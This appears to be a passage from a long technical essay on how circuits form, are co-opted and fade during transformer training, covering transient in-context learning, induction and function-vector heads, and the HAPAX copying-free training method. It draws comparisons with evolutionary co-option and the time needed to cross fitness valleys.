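A network can lose an ability during training even while its loss keeps falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) first reported this for in-context learning. A transformer learned to read labels from the prompt, then slowly switched to recalling labels stored in its weights. Earlier researchers had stopped training before the ability reached its peak, so it had looked permanent. Its disappearance was puzzling because reading the prompt was enough to solve the training task.

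In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the switch in a network small enough to analyze part by part. They found that both strategies used the same second layer, which makes the network a good place to look for co-option.

The two-layer transformer and its task resembled those in the 2024 clamping experiments, where the network saw two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third. In 2024 a character's label changed from one sequence to the next, but here each of 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, or memorise each class's label.

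### Four evaluations

Suppose character A always has the label 24 and B always has 25. Given the sequence A, 24, B, 25, A, both strategies produce 24, so we cannot tell them apart by accuracy on the training data. Singh and colleagues designed four evaluations that distinguish them.

| Evaluation | Example | Answer from copying the matching character's label | Answer from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
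| In-context | A, 0, B, 1, A | 0 | No useful answer |
| In-weights | C, 31, D, 47, A | No useful answer | 24 |
| Hybrid | C, 24, D, 47, A | No useful answer | 24 |
| Flip | A, 25, B, 24, A | 25 | 24 |

The hybrid evaluation differs from the in-weights one only in that the prompt includes the correct label, attached to the wrong character. After very long training, the network got only 0.08 percent of the in-weights sequences right, but it got 98.7 percent of the hybrid sequences right when scored only on its choice between the two labels in the prompt.

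The late strategy therefore combined memory with context. The network used memorised associations to choose between the labels in its context, and could almost never produce a label that was absent from it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. In the rest of this section, "the hybrid strategy" refers to this late strategy and "the in-context strategy" to the early one.

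The flip evaluation sets the two strategies against each other. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose to a peak early in training and later fell to zero. In between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies at varying strengths.

### The first layer changes and the second stays

The in-context strategy is an ordinary induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it. By the end of training, these heads instead attended from each label to itself, but the second-layer heads still selected one of the labels and copied it.

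Singh and colleagues suggest how one second layer could serve both strategies. The first layer may learn to convert each label into a typical image of the character it belongs to. The record at the label 24 would then hold the character that usually goes with that label, instead of the character that came before it. In both cases, the second layer would match the final character to a similar record. They could not check this directly, partly because eight small heads store 12,800 associations in an overlapping form.

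They tested which layer was responsible for the switch by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. In one experiment, they replaced every checkpoint's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as before. Checkpoints that had used the in-context strategy still used it, even though their second layer now came from a point in training when the network no longer did.

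The other experiment kept the first layer fixed from a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. The balance between the strategies stayed as it was at the chosen checkpoint, so changes in the first layer caused the switch. The swaps show that early and late versions of the second layer can be used interchangeably, though their individual weights may differ.

The trained network needed both layers. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on the hybrid evaluation fell from 98.7 to 57.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. Removing its contribution to the values had a similar effect. Yet a one-layer transformer learned the hybrid strategy just as well. The two-layer network came to depend on a layer that the task does not require, much as the fungal proton pump depends on a third protein.

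This dependence might be left over from the induction circuit, or it might develop in any network that has a first layer available. Singh and colleagues trained one network that could not form an induction circuit, which could help decide between these explanations, but they report only its accuracy and not how its layers depended on each other.

The second-layer heads also depended on one another. Each put only about 80 percent of its attention on the correct label. Sharpening one head's attention improved its performance when it worked alone, but often made the network worse when all eight heads were active. This is a form of epistasis, since the effect of changing one head depends on the others.

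### Why the in-context strategy appears at all

The hybrid strategy eventually becomes dominant, and it does not need the earlier in-context strategy as a scaffold. Singh and colleagues tested this by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. The in-context strategy never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on nearly the same schedule.

Another possibility was that the random starting weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads that supported the in-context strategy, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. The strategy still appeared, but slightly later.

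They found instead that learning to memorise helped the network learn the in-context strategy. They trained a new network on sequences in which a character's label changed every time, so that only the in-context strategy could work. Learning stalled on a plateau, even though the same kind of network had learned this strategy quickly when the data also allowed memorisation. When the researchers fixed the second layer's weights at their values from the end of the standard run, learning was fast again.

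That result fits the earlier clamping experiments, where the plateau shortened as the researchers supplied more of the circuit. But the clamped weights came from a network that had once used the in-context strategy, and they might have kept some trace of it. A stricter test needed a second layer from a network that had never used that strategy.

Singh and colleagues trained a network only on hybrid sequences, in which copying the label of a matching character is impossible. They took the second layer from various points in this run, clamped it in a new network, and trained that network on the data with changing labels. The new network learned the in-context strategy only if the layer came from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the first network's training. In that window, the half-formed hybrid circuit acted as a stepping-stone circuit. This is causal evidence because the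 researchers controlled which layer the new network received.

The researchers think layers from after the window had become too specialised. But the layer from the end of the standard run worked. Perhaps the earlier in-context strategy had a lasting effect on it, or perhaps the standard data kept it general by rewarding both strategies. The two runs differed in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

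The window also complicates the claim that the hybrid strategy enables the in-context one. In the standard run, the in-context strategy was already near its peak after about 3 million sequences. A run with only hybrid sequences took more than three times as long to produce a usable second layer. The comparison is rough, because a clamped layer cannot improve and so may have to be better formed from the start, but it suggests that in ordinary training both strategies helped form the layer.

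The researchers also took checkpoints from the hybrid-only run and continued training them on the standard data. The in-context strategy appeared and then faded if the checkpoint was early, but it never appeared if the hybrid strategy had already formed. The in-context strategy therefore has to form quickly, before the hybrid strategy has removed most of the error.

### A loss with shared and competing factors

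Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a toy model with four vectors. It extends their earlier model, in which several parts multiply to give a target:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

A star marks a vector's target, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector *a* represents the first layer's attention to the previous token, and *d* its attention to the label itself. The vectors *b* and *c* represent the second layer, which both strategies use.

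The structure is easier to see with single numbers whose targets are all 1:

L = [(1 − *abc*)² + μ] × (1 − *dbc*)² + α*a*²*d*²

The bracket is the error of the in-context strategy plus a constant μ. It is multiplied by the error of the hybrid strategy, so reducing either error lowers the loss. The constant keeps the bracket from reaching zero, so only a perfect hybrid strategy can remove the first term. The last term penalises having *a* and *d* at the same time, since a first-layer head that attends to the previous token has less attention left for the label itself.

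With μ and α both at 0.1, as in the researchers' simulation, the loss is as follows.

| State | *a* | *d* | *b* and *c* | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context strategy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| In-context strategy, hybrid half formed | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.05 |
| Both strategies complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid strategy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the in-context strategy has removed most of the loss, increasing *d* lowers the loss further, and as *d* grows, the penalty makes it worthwhile to reduce *a*. With *b* and *c* held at 1, gradient descent can go from the in-context strategy to the hybrid one without crossing a fitness valley, because the loss falls all the way.

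The researchers made the hybrid strategy slower by giving *d* 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each. Even a slow strategy helps at the start, because *b* and *c* receive a gradient from both strategies. In the version with single numbers, if all four start small and equal, adding *d* roughly doubles the gradient on *b* and *c*. As *b* and *c* grow, the gradient on *a* grows too.

In the simulation, the hybrid mechanism's error rose briefly when the in-context mechanism was nearly complete. The researchers then re-examined the transformer's loss curves and found a similar small bump, which they do not fully understand.

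In the model, if μ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss, and the faster one should persist. Singh and colleagues therefore tried to remove a disadvantage of the in-context strategy. They reasoned that it has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy compares the drawing with something fixed. When they made the matching drawing in the prompt identical to the final one, the in-context strategy persisted. With the same change, it showed no sign of decline during the run in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) also found that exact copies in the prompt made in-context learning stronger and more stable.

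### Is this co-option?

The second layer fits the basic definition of co-option. It already had a use, and it went on to serve a different strategy when the first layer began to supply it with different records. Its own operation stayed nearly the same. The receptor for aldosterone has a similar history, since its function changed little when a new hormone began to act through it. The weight swaps are stronger evidence that the second layer was reused than a resemblance between early and late attention patterns would be.

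But the order of events is less clear in the network than in the receptor. The receptor appears to be older than aldosterone, so the hormone probably did not help shape it. In the network, the hybrid strategy probably shaped the second layer from early on, before the strategy controlled the output. Singh and colleagues describe this as later strategies affecting earlier ones. This requires no foresight, because a weak version of the later strategy is already present and affecting the gradient.

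The hybrid strategy can develop a suitable second layer even if the in-context strategy never existed, so co-option was not the only possible route to the final network. The most accurate description is that the two strategies developed a shared layer, and one of them then took it over.

### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

The fading of in-context learning is well replicated, but the shared second layer is not. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) found the same fading in a one-layer transformer with an MLP. All three also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication, but it does show that the fading can occur without a second attention layer to share. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the fading on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only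 on the current one.

In-context learning does not always fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that it persisted in experiments on synthetic data and handwritten characters. The order can also reverse. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), Ku, Griffiths and Chan made memorising easier by reducing the number of character classes from 1,623 to 100. The network then relied on memory first and on the prompt later.

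Ku and colleagues compare the usual order with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appears in response to the environment later develops without that trigger. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop without a particular wing vein. After he bred from those flies for generations, the trait appeared without the heat. Ku and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms are equivalent, but they ask whether early in-context learning might be a scaffold for memorising complex tasks. In Singh and colleagues' simpler task, blocking early in-context learning made little difference.

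The closest independent comparison comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), who trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains. When the set had between about 94 and 7,000 chains, an induction circuit formed first and later gave way to a circuit that identified which memorised chain had produced the sequence. The two circuits again shared a layer, this time the first, which attended to the previous symbol in both. The second layer changed from attending to matching positions to averaging over the whole sequence.

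Gibson and colleagues' interventions support the idea that timing matters. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the induction circuit formed only with about ten times as many chains. In that experiment, faster memorisation hindered the other strategy.

Whether strategies help each other may depend on whether they share parts. In the two-layer model that Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, the memorised answer goes straight from the input to the output without using any of the induction circuit. Memorisation comes first and reduces the induction circuit's gradient roughly to the share of examples that memorisation gets wrong, so a 19 percent failure rate would leave about 19 percent of the usual gradient. In a three-layer version, the researchers say that two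 induction circuits that share a first-layer head cooperate, while a third circuit that uses the same layers differently competes with both.

Other explanations of the fading do not involve shared parts. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) assumes that memorisation and generalisation happen in separate circuits, and attributes the fading to their different learning speeds. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts when the switch happens in three tasks from a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. One of these tasks requires only counting, so it does not need an induction circuit.

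Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples and cannot form circuits. As they added training examples, its predictions on new tasks first improved and then got worse. They show that the solution that works on new tasks is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so the method passes through it before memorising. The fading of in-context learning is therefore not by itself evidence of co-option. The case for co-option depends on the experiments with weight swaps and clamped second layers, which no independent group appears to have repeated.

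The original result also depends on details of the network and its training data. The in-context strategy did not emerge in the two-layer model when it used either of two other common ways of encoding position. When the model had MLPs and was trained on five drawings per class instead of 20, the in-context strategy faded and then returned, so the researchers could not tell which strategy would eventually dominate. In-context learning showed the same early decline in the 12-layer transformer but had not fully faded when training stopped. The researchers did not report weight swaps for that model.

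Language models can also have memorised answers that conflict with the prompt. In one example from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, the prompt included the city where an invented person lived, followed by a question about where they lived. The original model repeated the city in the prompt, but a fine-tuned version sometimes gave a different one. This example doesn't show whether memorised information and information from the prompt pass through the same heads.

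## What becomes of early induction heads

In Singh and colleagues' small network, an induction circuit formed early and later fell out of use, and blocking it barely affected the strategy that replaced it. Language models also form induction heads early, often in the first few percent of training. Those heads could be a step that later mechanisms need, a passing stage, or a permanent part of the model. Researchers can tell these apart by both preventing the circuit from forming and, in a separate experiment, removing it after training.

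| Role of the early circuit | Effect on a later ability of preventing the circuit | Effect of removing it from the finished model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed step | Harm or delay | Little |
| Passing stage | Little | Little |
| Permanent part | Harm | Harm |

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for few-shot learning. For example, given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", the model has to answer "Nairobi". An induction head cannot copy "Nairobi", because the word is not in the prompt.

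Function-vector heads are better suited to such tasks. Their output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, in this case naming a capital. To find them, researchers give a model examples with shuffled answers, which obscure the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on examples with correct answers. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

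Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2 percent of heads by each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

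This correlation can distort ablation results, because switching off the strongest induction heads also disables some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, sparing the top 2 percent of heads of the other kind. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

| Heads switched off | Few-shot accuracy | Gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens |
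| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads only | Fell about as much as with random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Affected more, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads only | Fell substantially | Affected less |

The two measures therefore capture different abilities, which explains much of the disagreement with earlier studies. Model size explains some of the rest. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, but function-vector heads were relatively more important in larger models.

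By the end of training, most induction heads in the larger models are not part of few-shot learning, though they still help predict ordinary text. They could have helped few-shot learning develop earlier in training.

### Heads that change from one kind to the other

Yin and Steinhardt looked for such a step in seven Pythia models, using eight checkpoints from each. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training.

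Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No function-vector head became an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, a step toward a more effective mechanism that gradually replaces them. The one-way change supports this, as does the fact that function-vector heads form later and in slightly deeper layers. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

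The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, the heads keep doing induction, and their induction scores fall only because they split their attention among more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads that lack strong induction scores still does great harm, which would be surprising if induction were essential to how these heads work.

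This objection is weaker than it looks, because the ablation spared only the top 2 percent of induction heads. Function-vector heads typically rank not far below that cutoff, so the ones it removed may still have been doing some induction.

The timing is also ambiguous. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000. Induction may have caused that early rise, but many other things improve at that stage of training. As a more direct test, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

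### Training a model without a reward for copying

It is hard to stop a language model from learning to copy when its training text rewards copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to copy anyway by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of every head whose induction score passed a threshold, a 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

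HAPAX is a training method that omits from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. In "red fox saw red fox", the second "fox" completes a pair that has already occurred, so the model still reads it, but predicting it correctly doesn't lower the loss. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 31.7 percent. They trained an ordinary model on the same text for comparison.

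HAPAX removes the incentive to copy and also discourages copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the next token has *not* followed the current token before, so an exact copy would be wrong.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. To test whether learning from fewer tokens explained the difference, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, that model scored 93.5 percent on the copying test, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model.

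The researchers also tested the models on 34 abstract tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt. Each prompt had five worked examples.

| Abstract tasks | Ordinary model (percent correct) | HAPAX model (percent correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34, with the right answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Four word tasks, such as plurals and past tenses | 30.3 | 39.8 |
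| Eight translation tasks | 4.3 | 6.1 |

The table includes the second row because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do well by repeating a label from the examples. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the ordinary model scored 64.6 percent in the standard test but 2.7 percent when the right label was missing from the examples.

That version of the test has the opposite bias, because it favours a model that avoids repetition. The HAPAX model's score on the same task rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent when the right label was missing from the examples. The HAPAX model also did better on both the word tasks and the translation tasks, which give a fairer comparison because excluding the answer made almost no difference to either model's score.

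The two models also began to learn abstract tasks at about the same time, as measured by tests whose examples did not include the right answer. The pattern was similar in two more pairs of training runs and in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

The loss gap that Olsson and colleagues used, by contrast, rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the HAPAX model, even as that model learned abstract tasks. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's separation of the two measures.

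### Is induction a stepping stone?

The HAPAX model formed far fewer induction heads. Şahin and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to the token that an induction head should copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80 percent at some point, and they emerged suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made that token less likely instead of copying it, compared with two in the ordinary model.

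Function-vector heads formed anyway, and switching them off still harmed performance on abstract tasks. This is strong evidence against the first conjecture if the conjecture means that function-vector heads *need* an earlier stage of strong induction. The abrupt formation of induction heads is not necessary either.

A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true. Ordinary training may co-opt induction heads as a convenient starting point for function-vector heads, even though function-vector heads can form without them. It is also possible that function-vector heads need only a little induction, since HAPAX did not eliminate copying, and the model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on repeated sequences.

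Some of the remaining induction may have come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. A few heads therefore had a slight tendency towards induction before any training, which appeared once they received information about the previous token.

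A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that resembled a repeat, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89 percent, but average accuracy on the abstract tasks fell to 10.9 percent. The drop could mean that abstract learning benefits from some copying, but the model also lost much of its other training signal because this version masked 52.5 percent of all tokens.

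The models also differed in how much they depended on previous-token heads. Switching off the two strongest brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads. How necessary a part becomes can therefore depend on what training rewarded, even when the resulting models have similar abilities.

### An earlier test with grammar

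*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) had already tested an early structure by suppressing it during training. The structure was the set of attention patterns mentioned earlier, which link grammatically related words in the language model BERT and form shortly before the model gains grammatical ability.

The researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

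Here L₀ is the usual loss. A positive λ penalises the attention pattern and a negative λ encourages it. In the grammar test, the model chooses between a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Usual loss | Grammar score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
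| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Using a penalty to suppress the pattern throughout training harmed the grammatical ability that develops later, unlike suppressing induction in the HAPAX model. But this meant the model lacked the pattern both while learning grammar and when tested. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern matters for grammar, but not whether the model needs it only while learning grammar or continues to rely on it afterwards.

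Studying only finished models would have been misleading, because across 25 BERT models trained from different starting weights, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability.

The timing of the suppression mattered too. Brief suppression slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With longer suppression, a different strategy began to form at about step 6,000, and the grammatical pattern then never made its usual jump. The model did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while this other strategy was forming. Singh and colleagues' small network had a similar window, since its in-context strategy could form only before the hybrid one had taken over.

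Timing also affects whether and when induction heads form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that induction could predict during short periods of training. Induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Extra weight earlier in training delayed them or prevented them from forming. The network apparently has to reach a certain state before more practice at copying helps, so induction heads may themselves depend on an earlier stage.

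The single-class neurons in image classifiers, which Saphra suggested might be vestigial, are a clearer example of a passing stage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that switching these neurons off did more damage early in training than later, except in a late part of the network, where they stayed important. A fully trained network could perform well without them.

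### The function persists while the heads change

Even if a model uses induction throughout training, it may not use the same heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. One task was to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann passed the salt to", where the answer is "Tom". Some heads weakened or were replaced by others, but the overall method stayed the same and performance generally did not decline.

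A possible reason is that heads can compensate for one another. When Chen, Luo and Pan changed the training data of a 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker at induction while others became stronger. They did not see this in their 14-million-parameter model, where the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured the turnover of induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its attention to other positions. The overlap between the early and final circuits is the number of heads in both divided by the number in either.

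The circuit at formation and the final circuit shared only about a third of their combined heads (0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE). In OLMoE, attention in the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. Other heads joined late, including one in Pythia that reached 113 times the baseline.

OLMo's overlap is low because its circuit began with one head and gained two more, not because any head dropped out. The evidence that early heads lose their function therefore comes from only two models. The final circuits also had only three or four heads each, so a single head changes the overlap a lot.

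The overlap also depends on the selection threshold, ranging from 0.2 to 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 times the baseline. The Pythia analysis has no checkpoints between 1.1 billion and 6.3 billion tokens, and the first available OLMoE checkpoint comes after 20 billion, when induction heads had already formed. Xu's "formation" circuit is therefore the earliest one visible in these checkpoints, and it may already have changed since it first appeared. Each model also had only one training run.

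### Which early heads still matter?

A head can lose the attention pattern of an induction head and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by switching off heads and measuring how often the model correctly completed a repeated pair of random tokens.

The early heads changed in two main ways. Some became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Sinks are widespread in language models with 100 million parameters or more, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion paper by Xu. Other early heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence.

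| Heads switched off in the finished model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia: early induction heads that became sinks | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: an early induction head that became a sink | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: an early induction head that became a duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: a head that was always a duplicate-token head | −3.2 |

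Switching off the same early heads in Pythia lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, but by the end of training they no longer mattered for this task. Unlike an entrenched protein surface, an induction head can lose its function without harm if other heads have taken it over.

Ablations show that OLMoE's duplicate-token heads still contribute to induction. Xu argues that they had moved to a different role in the same circuit, because finding a token's earlier occurrence is one way to begin induction, as in GPT-2's second version of the circuit. The ablations don't show that the duplicate-token heads feed into the induction heads this way. Even so, counting the heads whose attention patterns changed overstates how many stopped contributing.

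These effects are small in absolute terms because the finished models completed only about 4 to 5 percent of the random pairs correctly. A loss of 3 points is therefore most of their accuracy. For comparison, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers. For the last head in the table, this lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points. The change from induction to duplicate-token head occurred only in OLMoE, so nobody knows how common it is.

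Xu's "retired" heads may also have other uses. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads turn into function-vector heads in models including Pythia 1B, but Xu's categories did not include function-vector heads. Xu's test used random tokens, which demonstrate no task, so a function-vector head could look like an idle sink there and still be active on a few-shot prompt. Measuring induction and function-vector scores on the same heads throughout training would show whether the heads that stop copying become idle or serve another function.

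## What the cases share and where evolution and training differ

The table compares the main cases. Some are proteins, one is a population of computer programs, and the rest are neural networks.

| Case | What had to work together | Did the intermediates help? | What became of earlier parts | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fungal proton pump | Three ring proteins | The pump worked throughout, with no known gain from the third protein | Two copies of one protein each lost a different binding surface | Reconstructed proteins in living yeast |
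| Aldosterone and its receptor | A hormone and a receptor | The receptor already responded to other hormones | The receptor took on a new hormone | A reconstructed receptor in hamster cells |
| Bacterial flagellum | Products of about forty genes | Unknown, though partial versions have uses today | Several parts have relatives with other jobs | Comparison of living bacteria |
| EQU in digital organisms | 35 instructions in one organism | Mostly, when simpler functions earned rewards | 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions | Runs with and without the rewards |
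| Induction circuit | Recording the previous token, matching and copying | Very little at first | Previous-token heads probably helped to predict phrases before induction | Clamping and smeared keys |
| Chained retrieval | One step for each link | Yes, when the loss scored every link | Later heads went on using earlier ones | Training with and without intermediate answers |
| Two strategies in one network | Two layers | Both strategies lowered the loss | The second layer kept its job while the first changed | Swapped and clamped layers |
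| Function-vector heads | No strong induction heads required | Induction heads helped with other predictions | Some induction heads changed roles | Training without a reward for copying |

In almost every row, something useful existed before the full set of parts did. When researchers removed the rewards for intermediate steps in two of these cases, the digital organisms and chained retrieval, every run failed. Researchers have only inferred that the flagellum had useful intermediates.

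Co-option occurs in both evolution and training, and either partner can be the older one. Aldosterone's receptor came before the hormone, but other hormones may be older than their receptors. *Evolution of Minimal Specificity and Promiscuity in Steroid Hormone Receptors* concludes that the ancestral steroid receptor responded only to oestrogens. If so, animals were making progestagens and androgens, which are intermediates in oestrogen synthesis, before any receptor detected them. The amphioxus study described earlier disputes that the ancestral receptor bound oestrogens, so this order is less certain than the one for aldosterone.

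Scaffolding has the weakest support. The nearest example is the digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues, most of which lost a simpler function when EQU appeared. But many of the instructions used for the simpler functions stayed in use, so this is at least as much an example of co-option.

### How each process credits a part

A mutation spreads or disappears together with much of the genome around it, and natural selection does not measure its separate contribution. Gradient descent computes a slope of the loss for each weight, which depends on the current values of all the other weights.

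This matters most while the parts are weak. Suppose three parts each have a strength of 0.1 and the benefit is the product of the three strengths, 0.001. A mutation that raises one strength to 0.11 raises the benefit to 0.0011. If fitness is one plus the benefit, the mutant's advantage is about 0.0001. In a population of 1,000, that is well below 1/(2*N*) = 0.0005, so the mutation spreads only slightly more often than a neutral one. In a population of a million, selection can favour it, although about 9,998 of every 10,000 such mutants are still lost by chance.

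Gradient descent would raise all three strengths together. Its advantage is that it can use very small improvements in many parts at once. Random sampling of the training data can hide a weak slope at any one step, but these errors tend to cancel over many steps. However, the slope does not measure how useful a part would be if the others were much stronger.

### What an unhelpful first step costs

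Evolution can also reach a useful pair of mutations when the first brings no benefit. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long this takes in organisms that reproduce without sex. They distinguish a fitness valley from a fitness plateau, where the intermediates are just as fit as the starting genotype.

Suppose each of the two mutations arises at a rate of *μ* = 10⁻⁸ per individual per generation in a population of *N* = 1,000,000. The first mutation alone is neutral, and the double mutant has an advantage of *b* = 0.01. New single mutants then arise at a rate of *Nμ* = 0.01 per generation, or one every hundred generations.

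Most lineages with only the first mutation die out quickly. A lineage has about a 1/*T* chance of lasting *T* generations, by which time it has grown to about *T* individuals and had about *T*² opportunities for the second mutation. At each opportunity, the chance that the mutation occurs and the double mutant spreads is *μb* = 10⁻¹⁰. A lineage is therefore likely to succeed once *T*² reaches 10¹⁰, which takes about 100,000 generations. The chance of lasting that long is √(*μb*) = 10⁻⁵. Since 0.01 new lineages arise per generation, successful double mutants appear at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per generation.

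If the first mutation reduces its carriers' fitness by *s* = 0.01, selection keeps the lineage from growing much beyond 1/*s* = 100 individuals, so even a lucky lineage gets only about 10,000 opportunities to acquire the second mutation. The chance of success for each new single mutant falls to *μb*/*s* = 10⁻⁸.

| How the pair arises | Rate per generation | Expected wait | At one generation an hour |
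| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each mutation adds 1 percent to fitness | *Nμb* = 10⁻⁴ for each step | 20,000 generations | 2.3 years |
| The first mutation is neutral | *Nμ*√(*μb*) = 10⁻⁷ | 10 million generations | 1,100 years |
| The first mutation costs 1 percent | *Nμ*²*b*/*s* = 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion generations | 1.1 million years |
| Both mutations occur in the same birth | *Nμ*²*b* = 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion generations | 114 million years |

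The top row leaves out the time each mutation takes to spread. It also uses *b* as the chance of fixation, half the value given by the earlier 2*s* rule, because the number of offspring varies more randomly in this model.

If every double mutant were certain to spread, *b* would drop out of the formulas, and the rates would be *Nμ*√*μ* = 10⁻⁶ with a neutral intermediate and *Nμ*²/*s* = 10⁻⁸ with a harmful one. These rates are too high, because a mutation with a one percent advantage usually disappears by chance soon after it arises.

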